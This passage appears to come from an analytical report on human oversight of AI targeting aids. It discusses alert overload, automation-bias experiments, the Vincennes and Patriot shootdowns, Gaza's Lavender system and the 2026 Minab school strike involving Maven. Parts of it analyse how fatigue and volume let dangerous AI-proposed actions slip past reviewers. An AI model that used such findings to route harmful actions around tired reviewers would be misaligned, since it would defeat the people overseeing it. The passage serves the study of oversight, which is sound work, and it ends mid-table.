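Going from 18 to 19 alerts an hour more than doubles the wait. At 20 or more, the queue keeps growing for as long as the busy period lasts. Waits may be even longer in battle than when alerts arrive at random, because one event can set off many alerts. If 40 arrive at once, the last waits 117 minutes, and a second operator would only cut that to 57. By then, a launcher that was due to leave in six minutes would be gone. Headquarters therefore need to plan staffing around the busiest hour instead of the daily total of alerts.

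### Ways to reduce the load

Graded alerts show how likely an item is to be real. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested alerts that used colour or spoken words to show how likely a signal was. Participants did a tracking task while judging whether sets of numbers contained a signal. The researchers found that such alerts could help people divide their attention between the tasks without necessarily adding to their mental load. More recently, Schuler found that people who were told how reliable an aid was adapted to it only slightly faster than people who had to learn from experience.

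In the 10,000-track example, a designer could mark the 57 alerts that pass the strict setting as urgent and the other 152 as advisory. The urgent alerts would take just under three hours a day. Only about 1.3 per cent of the advisory alerts would be real, so operators might well start to ignore them. The unit would still do about as well as under the strict setting, as long as the advisory alerts made no sound and did not cover the map.

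Grouping the advisory alerts reduces the time operators spend switching between tasks. Reviewing the 152 alerts one at a time, at two minutes each plus a minute to switch tasks, would take 456 minutes. Reviewing them in batches of about ten, with one switch per batch, would take 320. Batching delays the review of some alerts, so it is unsuitable for moving targets. Grouping approval requests is riskier, because one "approve all" button could cover 19 launchers and a bus. A group works better when its items belong to one plan. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they are shown and only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Part of this difference may be because plans give people more to disagree with.

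Test items are made-up cases that supervisors insert among the real ones. Airport security systems already do this by adding images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of bags. If a unit added 20 realistic test items to the 209 daily alerts, the share that deserved action would rise from about 4 per cent to 13, which might give operators more reason to look. The test items would take an extra hour a day. They would also measure r directly, but slowly. If an operator caught 10 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent. Estimating it to within three points either way would take about 1,000 test items. The system would also have to ensure that nobody could act on a fictitious target or pass it to another unit as real.

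Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that no one person reviews too much of the AI's work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes moving people between versions of a task with and without AI help, which would give them a rest from reviewing and keep their skills in use. It also recommends removing output targets that discourage scrutiny and separating reviewers from those who benefit from an approval. In a headquarters, that would rule out judging officers by the number of targets they approve. None of these proposals has yet been properly tested in targeting. Each handover also risks losing information about the situation, so a unit should avoid changing operators in the middle of an engagement.

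A cap limits how many requests each person receives. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated human review of 125 proposed actions by a coding agent. The software allowed some actions automatically and sent the rest to a reviewer. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then became 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, until reliability reached a minimum of 20 per cent. When the reviewer saw every action, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42 per cent when the reviewer saw only 64 per cent of the actions. These results depend on the assumed rate of fatigue, which Turan did not measure in real people. The simulation therefore shows that a cap can improve safety, but it does not establish what the cap should be.

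A targeting cell also could not use the cap in the same way, because actions the reviewer did not see in the simulation went ahead if the software rated them safe enough. Where policy requires a person to select each target, either a cap must limit how many strikes the system can propose or the unit must add qualified people. If each decision takes five minutes, one operator can make at most 12 an hour, even if the software can propose hundreds.

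## Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Tired or overloaded operators are less likely to correct the machine's mistakes, but even a rested operator with only one case to judge may miss them. Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured this by giving people recommendations that are sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow the wrong ones.

### The first measurements

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment in 1999 as *Does automation bias decision-making?* Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. Eighty students used a simplified flight simulator for eight sessions of about eight minutes each. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had an automated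 aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and map were always right.

Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), while those without it missed 0.18 of them (3 per cent). These were errors of omission. Students with the aid also made errors of commission, acting on wrong advice. On average, they followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 per cent), although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Only one student followed none of them, and 23 per cent followed all six.

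The group with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. It got about 11 more events right when the aid was correct, but about two fewer when the aid failed to announce an event and about four fewer when it gave wrong instructions. A buyer who compared only the totals would choose the aid, but its users would also make kinds of mistakes that people without it rarely or never made.

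The students estimated that the aid announced about 81 per cent of events, when the true figure was 94 per cent, so they did not follow it because they overrated it. Those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. But they answered that question after the sessions, so some may have agreed as a way of explaining mistakes they had already made.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the results as a warning about cockpit design, although the participants were not pilots. Cummings found signs of the same problem in a military task. While planning a control screen for the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk missile, she worked out which steps to automate. A test of a prototype of the decision aid then revealed a potential for automation bias. In 2004 she published a paper on automation bias in time-critical decision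 support, and her later experiment with Mitchell, described above, found similar but inconclusive signs.

### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and the operator catches 30 per cent of the wrong ones, close to the 35 per cent of wrong instructions that Skitka's students resisted. Seventy wrong recommendations get through. If the operator also rejects 5 per cent of the 900 correct recommendations, another 45 outcomes are wrong. The total is 115, 15 more than if the operator had approved everything.

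This operator is still worth having if a wrong approval does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, because the operator catches 30 mistakes but rejects 45 good recommendations. As with the choice of default, that is more likely to be true for a planned strike than for missile defence.

Automation bias adds to the 70 mistakes the operator accepts. Algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, adds to the 45 correct recommendations the operator rejects. Efforts to reduce one can increase the other. This operator's sensitivity (d′), a signal detection measure of how well someone tells mistakes from correct recommendations, is about 1.1. If a warning about automation bias made the operator suspicious enough to catch 60 per cent of the mistakes, but provided no better evidence for identifying them, the share of correct recommendations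 rejected would rise from 5 to about 19 per cent.

| Operator | Wrong recommendations approved | Correct recommendations rejected | Total wrong outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Catches 30%, rejects 5% of correct ones | 70 | 45 | 115 |
| More suspicious, same evidence | 40 | about 174 | about 214 |
| Catches 60% with better evidence, still rejects 5% | 40 | 45 | 85 |

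An experiment that counts only how often people follow wrong advice cannot tell a discerning operator from a stubborn one.

### Nine thousand people and ten aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task. The participants were 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. They had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features hidden.

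In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The survey software randomized whether the recommendation was correct, whether it came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and whether that adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index of AI background. With AI advice, the predicted chance of changing an answer was 20 per cent for people with the least background, rose to 25 per cent as background increased, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

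The differences are modest, and the top of the curve is based on few people, because three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1. Switching also isn't necessarily a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, or 53 per cent, when guessing would have produced 50. People who do little better than guessing have good reason to follow an extensively tested adviser. If correct and incorrect advice were equally common, the adviser disagreed with participants in about half the rounds, and they switched in slightly under half of those. Given what the survey had told them, many may have relied on the advice too little.

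A smaller analysis gives better evidence that knowledge helps. It covered people with low practice scores who changed their answer on AI advice, and measured how often the change corrected a mistake rather than spoiled a right answer. That share rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background increased.

### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They had invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course and offered a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

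| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Switched to a wrong answer when the AI advice was wrong (modelled, with 95% confidence interval) | 8.3% (4.4 to 12.1) | 18.2% (15.0 to 21.3) |

The modelled figures are more useful because they exclude rounds in which the advice was correct. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did.

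Even the modelled figures understate how persuasive the wrong advice was, because the analysis did not count people as following it if they had already made the same mistake. If the practice scores are a guide, wrong advice contradicted about half of the public's first answers and three-quarters of the cadets'. The public would then have changed their answers to match the advice in about 35 per cent of those disagreements, and the cadets in about 11 per cent.

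Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets better calibrated, though they acknowledge they cannot prove it. In partial support, the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 per cent against 4.6), while the public changed theirs about equally often under both descriptions (11.7 and 11.4 per cent).

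Other explanations are possible. The cadets were better at identifying aircraft, although a gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores. They were all at one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries and answered three years earlier. Cadets were also less willing to change their answers in general, which would reduce automation bias even if they were no better at judging the advice. The effect of AI education is especially uncertain, because a person's AI background did not predict following wrong advice once the model adjusted for the other factors.

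### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much higher rates of deference. Its first experiment involved 135 students, and its second involved 423 American adults online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images in succession, each shown for 0.65 seconds with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot then gave its opinion, after which they could change their answer and had to decide whether to fire a missile.

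The researchers showed participants pictures of children and of drone-strike damage so that they would take the task seriously. The robot's introduction included a warning that it could make mistakes. It did not analyse the images, and it disagreed with participants in half of the rounds regardless of who was right.

| Result | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
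| Kept their identification when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Correct before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. Students deferred about as often to a projected robot as to a life-sized one in the room. Online, participants changed their answer in 65.1 per cent of disagreements even when the robot was an inert machine that gave its verdicts in a text box. That setup is closer to what an operator would see on a military system.

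Participants mostly changed their answers when they were unsure. In the first experiment, students who kept their answer despite the robot's disagreement had been 66 per cent confident in it beforehand, against 49 per cent for those who changed it. Participants were also less likely to change their answer after identifying civilians than after identifying enemies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that it may be harder to persuade people to attack than to persuade them not to, which would offer some protection against wrongful strikes.

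The task was a memory test under severe time pressure, and Holbrook and colleagues say it bears no resemblance to military procedures for identifying threats. Participants also got no feedback that could have shown them the robot's advice was random. An unsure person who defers to a machine that claims to process such images is not foolish. The experiment shows how far people will defer when they cannot check the advice, so it is most relevant to an operator who has only a label, a score and thirty seconds to decide.

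### Rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion gets less attention than automation bias in debates about military AI, perhaps because a strike that never happened leaves no victims to investigate. But software can also warn against an attack, and an operator who dismisses a correct alert that a warehouse has become a clinic makes the same kind of error as one who dismisses a correct identification of a launcher. A later section covers the USS Vincennes, whose crew rejected correct machine output and shot down an airliner.

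People often become reluctant to use software after seeing it fail. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which a failure increased distrust even of systems that were normally highly reliable. An operator who sees the software mislabel a tractor as a launcher may discount its later correct labels.

Confidence in one's own ability has a similar effect. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who got every practice round right changed their answers on AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for people who got none right. That is sensible, since they needed less help. However, when the adviser had been extensively tested, they switched in about 24 per cent of rounds if it was a human analyst and about 20 per cent if it was an algorithm. The advice was equally good in both cases, so this gap looks like a small amount of genuine aversion to algorithms.

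Kahn and colleagues report much larger numbers. They count algorithm aversion in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 per cent of the public's, and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups. These figures are probably much too high. The 702 members of the public each had five easier rounds, and about 45 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 1,580 rounds with advice. The analysis covers 1,592, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. If about 800 of these rounds had correct advice, the 718 counted as aversion would be 90 per cent of them. In many of those 718, the participant had probably already given the right answer and kept it. We therefore cannot tell from these data how common aversion was, or whether cadets were as prone to it as the public.

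Some people's distrust of a machine depends on the kind of question it is answering. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study, people received advice on ethical military decisions from either a robot or a human. Several people in the robot group doubted that a machine could give moral advice, and one wrote that it was "useful for intel" but not to be trusted for advice. Some refused to credit the robot even when they agreed with it. None mentioned following it blindly, but people may not notice or admit how much advice has influenced them. An operator with this attitude might question a recommendation to strike but accept the "launcher" label and the estimate of civilians it is based on.

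### Why better software can hide its mistakes

People may check a system less as it becomes more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This comparison does not show whether the cause is high accuracy or steady accuracy, since an aid that is sometimes poor may keep people alert even if its average accuracy is good.

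There are good reasons to expect the effect. An operator who checks 100 recommendations and finds nothing wrong starts to see checking as a poor use of time. Developers also tend to fix obvious mistakes first, so the remaining ones are likely to be more plausible. For example, a system that once mistook cows for launchers may now make that mistake only with decoys and long lorries.

If E is the number of wrong recommendations per 1,000 and r is the share that the operator catches, the number that get through is

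E × (1 − r)

If a system makes 100 wrong recommendations and the operator catches 30 per cent of them, 70 get through. If an upgrade reduces the mistakes to 80 but the operator relaxes and catches only 10 per cent, 72 get through, so the better software produces a slightly worse result. A large improvement outweighs the loss of vigilance, because if only ten recommendations are wrong, at most ten can get through, even if the operator checks nothing.

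The danger comes when conditions change. Suppose an operator has worked for months with the system that makes ten mistakes per 1,000, and has come to catch only 5 per cent of them. The unit then moves to new terrain, where the software makes 100 mistakes per 1,000 again. If the operator still catches only 5 per cent, 95 mistakes get through, compared with 70 when operators knew the software was mediocre.

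Testing the software alone is therefore not enough to predict how the operator and software will perform together. Testers also need to measure how often operators catch mistakes after a long run of correct recommendations, which none of the three large experiments did.

### Training and experience

A second experiment in Skitka's report tested several remedies on 144 students. They worked alone or in pairs on the same kind of simulator, and an aid again gave six wrong instructions. The researchers told some students that they *could* check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and told others that they *must*. A third group also learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

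Only the lesson about the errors made a clear difference. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those told they could check and 3.31 for those told they must. The lesson did not reduce errors of omission. That fits how the two errors arise, because a person who knows about automation bias can question an instruction on the screen, but when the aid misses an event, no instruction appears.

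Adding a second student did not help either. On average, students followed 54 per cent of the wrong instructions. If two students erred independently, both would follow a wrong instruction about 29 per cent of the time, but pairs did no better than individuals. The second student had arithmetic to do as well, and each may have relied on the other to check. Requiring a second officer to approve a strike could be equally ineffective if both officers look at the same screen and each assumes the other has examined the evidence.

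Professional experience does not ensure that people catch the machine's mistakes. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline-style automation with pilots who flew aircraft with electronic displays. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who *felt* accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they went back over their data, and careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. Still, the study suggests that putting an officer's name on an approval will not by itself produce careful checking.

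Some pilots also remembered seeing evidence that was not there, because they had expected it. After a wrongful strike, an operator could sincerely report having checked an image that never appeared on the screen. This is another reason for the system to keep a log.

Dratsch and colleagues reported in 2023 that wrong advice from software made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, though the less experienced seemed more likely to follow it. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a set of case studies, reports that poor interfaces contribute to the problem even among highly trained users such as pilots.

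People who work with a flawed system can also learn to make its mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, a 2023 series of three experiments, people classified images with help from a biased AI. In the third experiment, they kept making its errors after the researchers took the AI away, and the bias extended to ambiguous images. This complicates the proposal that operators should spend part of their time working without AI. They would still exercise their skills, but their judgments might not be independent of the software they had used.

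### From experiments to a targeting cell

Cadets lack the experience of serving targeting staff. They have never had to approve a strike, and most will serve for years before they have much authority over one. Research on serving officers consists mainly of surveys. After studying cadets' attitudes to future war with Robert Sparrow, Paul Lushenko studied trust in AI within the US military in *AI, trust, and the war room* (2025). He used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge hypothetical cases whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. According to Kahn and colleagues, the military people in these studies trusted AI in theory but had a conservative view of its proper use and oversight. Their caution is reassuring about the policies they would support, but it may not stop them from following a machine when it is wrong. Skitka's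 students also had doubts about their aid and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it could not show what happens in the tenth hour of a shift. The fall in catch rates among Anthropic's software testers suggests that fatigue would probably make people check less. The effect of danger is harder to predict. An officer whose own troops are under fire might examine a recommendation more closely because so much depends on it, or might accept it because a delay could get the troops killed.

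Participants also worked outside a chain of command and could reject a recommendation without explaining themselves to anyone. In a headquarters, an analyst who disagrees with the software may have to persuade a commander who wants the target approved, while an analyst who agrees doesn't have to make a case. If rejecting a recommendation takes a written justification and approving it takes one click, even a well-calibrated analyst has a reason to approve.

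## What do accidents and recent wars show?

Accidents and wars provide evidence from real danger, which laboratory studies lack. The two best-documented cases, from 1988 and 2003, involved air defence systems that predate modern AI, and official inquiries reconstructed both in detail. Accounts from Gaza, Iraq, Iran and Ukraine describe systems closer to current decision support, but most rely on unnamed officials or on statements by the armed forces involved.

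### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The cruiser's Aegis radar and weapons system tracked nearby aircraft and displayed their position, speed and altitude. Its data showed the airliner climbing inside a civilian air corridor. The airliner's transponder, which answers radar signals with an identifying code, was sending a civilian code.

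The crew came to believe that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them. An operator had reported a brief transponder reply of a type used by military aircraft. The crew looked for the flight in a printed airline timetable and missed it. One officer told the captain that the aircraft might be civilian, but the aircraft did not answer radio warnings, and other crew members called out that it was descending and gaining speed. The captain fired two missiles about seven minutes after the airliner took off, killing all 290 people on board.

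Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's formal investigation, which compared the ship's recorded data with the crew's testimony. His report found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the recordings contradicted claims that the aircraft was descending and transmitting a military code. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The report found that one officer had probably distorted the data unconsciously to fit the attack he expected, and called this "scenario fulfillment". The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had followed the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat.

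The correct altitude was available throughout, but the display made it hard to use. Aegis showed altitude as a number without indicating whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to remember one reading and compare it with the next during a gun battle. Nothing alerted the captain that his crew's spoken reports disagreed with the ship's radar. Such an alert would have had to compare the radar track with what people believed about it, which is harder than comparing readings from two sensors.

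The causes of two of the crew's errors are still uncertain. The military code may have come from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, if the operator's equipment was still pointed at the airport after the airliner had left. The crew also thought the airliner was descending. Later analysts pointed out that the airliner's track number had changed, and that the old number had passed to a US aircraft far away that was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received correct information about the wrong aircraft. If that happened, the mistake was due more to the system's reuse of numbers than to stress. O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that later investigations, including one by Newsweek, blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel.

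### Patriot, 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew sent an electronic challenge but got no reply identifying the aircraft as friendly, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed. Their battery also lacked the communications equipment to see the wider air traffic. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired because they believed a missile was heading for them.

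The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, whose report the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad because they covered weapons from around the world instead of those that Iraq was likely to have. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and had not taught them to spot false alarms. The board also concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. Waiting would have been a useful check, but it seemed the most dangerous choice to a crew who thought a missile was approaching.

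In the F/A-18 case, the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how an officer ordered the launchers readied, intending only to prepare. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. In effect, the officer expected the system to wait for consent, but it was working by exception. Laboratory participants made a similar mistake when different parts of their task had different levels of automation.

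In a January 2005 report summary, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot worked largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust its software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, when a crew would have no time to consider each target, but Patriot engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its missile warnings would be false.

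The remaining disagreement is mostly about emphasis. The British board and the Defense Science Board both found faults in the software, the identification equipment and the links between units. John Hawley, a psychologist who studied Patriot for the US Army, put more weight on training and on what he called "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation".

These shootdowns and the Vincennes case give little support to any general rule about trusting machines, because more trust in the data would have saved Flight 655 but less would have saved the Tornado. Each crew needed a quick way to test what they believed, such as an arrow beside the altitude showing climb or descent, or a display of how closely the track matched an actual Iraqi missile.

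### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli military has used two systems in Gaza that are often confused with each other. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in a 2023 interview that the military once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine produced 100 a day during the fighting in 2021.

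Most of the detailed claims come from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who wrote about the Gospel in November 2023 and Lavender in April 2024 for +972 Magazine and Local Call, two linked Israeli outlets. For the Lavender article he interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. Officers had checked several hundred of its choices by hand, found about 90 per cent to be correct, and received permission to use the list widely. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure the target was a man.

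If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At 20 minutes each, it would take 60 officers the same time. Checking the target's sex would catch a woman the system had marked, but not a man who shared a militant's name or had acquired his old phone. In the ping rule, r would therefore be close to zero for most of the errors that mattered.

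The 90 per cent figure also depends on whom the checkers counted as a militant. One of Abraham's sources said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A sample check that also treated such employees as militants would have counted them as correct identifications.

The Israeli military denied much of this account. It told The Guardian in April 2024 that it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom forces could attack. It said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the legal definition.

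The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a directive can require an independent examination that officers under pressure reduce to a few seconds. The 20 seconds covers only the identity check, though people often repeat it as the total time spent on a strike. Abraham's article describes later steps, including finding the person at home, choosing a bomb and estimating how many civilians it would kill. The figure also comes from a few people's recollections, and practice may have differed between units and over time. Logs of how long each file stayed open and how often officers rejected one would settle much of the dispute, but neither the military nor any inquiry appears to have published them.

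### The strikes in Iraq and Syria, February 2024

On 2 February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, after a drone attack killed three American soldiers in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg later that month that image-recognition software from Project Maven had helped find targets for these strikes. She said people checked the software's output at every step. The command had also tried software that suggested weapons and the order of attack, and she said it often did worse than people.

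Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, an Iraqi civilian, died in the strikes. When asked about his death, the US military said it could not determine whether AI had played a part.

That answer could mean that the command never recorded which targets the software had marked, that it recorded them without linking the record to each strike, or that it kept the link and later deleted it. Officials may also have disagreed about what counts as using AI, for example when software marked a building and an analyst later chose the same building from other evidence. In any of these cases, an inquiry cannot establish whether an analyst trusted a wrong label or reached a wrong conclusion without help. Any statistic on civilian deaths from AI-assisted strikes is also unreliable, because some of the deaths will not be classified either way.

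### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to O'Connor, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 within a month. That is one target every 86 seconds on the first day and about 430 a day over the month.

Staff had prepared the opening target list in advance, so these figures are a poor measure of how quickly people made decisions, though they are often used as one. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives a better indication, citing officials involved in a Pentagon investigation. Staff used to spend hours drawing up lists of proposed targets, including judging how each one served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. Intelligence analysts, imagery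 specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally take part in the process, and Maven now sits between the original intelligence and the later reviews.

The role of Anthropic's Claude, which supplied Maven's language functions, is less clear. The official's claim of a fivefold gain in speed does not show what Claude contributed to any particular strike. It might have summarised a file, answered an analyst's question or drafted a course of action, and a person would have to check each for a different kind of error.

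Faster targeting also didn't settle which targets were worth attacking. By July Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted. Iran was still attacking American forces in the region in November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that commanders use these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible, and that operators have very little time to review each one. Former officials also said the software had largely worked as programmed, but its users may have been unable to keep up.

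### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. There is still no final death toll. The Los Angeles Times reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Walls and new entrances had separated it from the base by about 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The American targeting database still listed the site as a Guard facility. Staff loaded it into Maven with other potential targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

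The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Central Command would lead the investigation (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). Central Command received an initial version of the report in April. In May, a US commander said the investigation was close to finished but "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). By October, Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still under way. What follows about the American side therefore comes mostly from officials who spoke anonymously.

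#### Old data

The clearest cause is the out-of-date database entry. One analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote to Hegseth that the school had "continued to be revalidated" as a target. He asked what procedures analysts have for raising a concern about a target, and what happens to the target after they do. If Kaine's account is correct, the problem was more than neglect, because people reviewed the entry and confirmed it without seeing the note that would have corrected it.

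Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, relays a CNN report that much of the data behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old. Analysts updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left many fixed sites for later. That order makes sense for keeping track of where targets are, but it works badly for tracking how buildings are used, because a building's use can change even though its location doesn't.

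Errors like this also happen without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers mistook it for a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases that should have prevented the strike did not show that the embassy had moved there.

#### Human decisions

The most serious claim about the people involved comes from CNN, which reported that senior commanders went ahead without re-verifying old information, even though alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform told users to do so. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites two sources who said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

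If this is right, the system sent a correct alert about the school, but it probably sent the same alert about many other targets, which would have made it easy to treat as routine. Suppose that half of the 1,000 first-day targets carried the alert and that each took 30 minutes to recheck. Rechecking them all would take 250 hours, or ten hours for 25 analysts. Divided by the more than 150 deaths in Minab, that is at most 100 minutes of an analyst's time per life, even if the other 499 checks had found nothing. Commanders who spent weeks planning the attack could presumably have found that time, or left the unchecked buildings off the first day's list.

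A better alert would also have distinguished between targets by what could have changed at each site. The warning "new walls and entrances since the last check" would have applied to far fewer sites than "data over ten years old", which applies equally to a runway and a school. However, only a system that could read the 2019 note or compare satellite images could have produced the more specific warning.

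Staff cuts removed another possible check. Hegseth had closed most of the Pentagon's units for reducing civilian harm, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site. The officials who described the investigation to the Los Angeles Times said such reviews had become routine, although no rule required them. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake.

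#### The part played by AI

The same officials said some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the AI in Maven. Some of these staff expected Maven to flag old information or inconsistencies in a target's file, but the officials did not know why. Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

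Both statements could be true, because software can meet its contract while its users believe it does more. Those users would assume that a file without a warning had passed a check. This is an error of reliance, except that the alert they relied on may never have existed. A line stating "no check for changes since 2013" would have corrected the belief and taken almost no effort to add.

This account is hard to reconcile with CNN's. If Maven's users were waiting for a warning that never came, the alerts in the target-development platform may not have reached them. If commanders saw the alerts and dismissed them, a missing feature in Maven mattered much less. Different people may also have seen different screens, so that those who prepared the files knew the data were old but those who reviewed the list did not. The remedy would be better connections between systems if the alerts never reached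 commanders, or a rule that someone other than the commander must clear an alert if commanders overrode them.

AI reportedly contributed indirectly, by making it quick to assemble a long target list from records that nobody had rechecked and by giving some users the false impression that the records had been checked. No published evidence shows that image recognition mislabelled the school or that a language model invented anything about it. Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that recheck a target's intelligence for inconsistencies and for facts that would rule out an attack. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these functions have already caught some anomalies. This suggests that such checks were technically possible before the strike, although it does not show that they would have caught this error.

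| If this alone had been different | Likely effect on the strike |
|---|---|
| The 2019 note had reached the main database | The site would probably have lost its military label |
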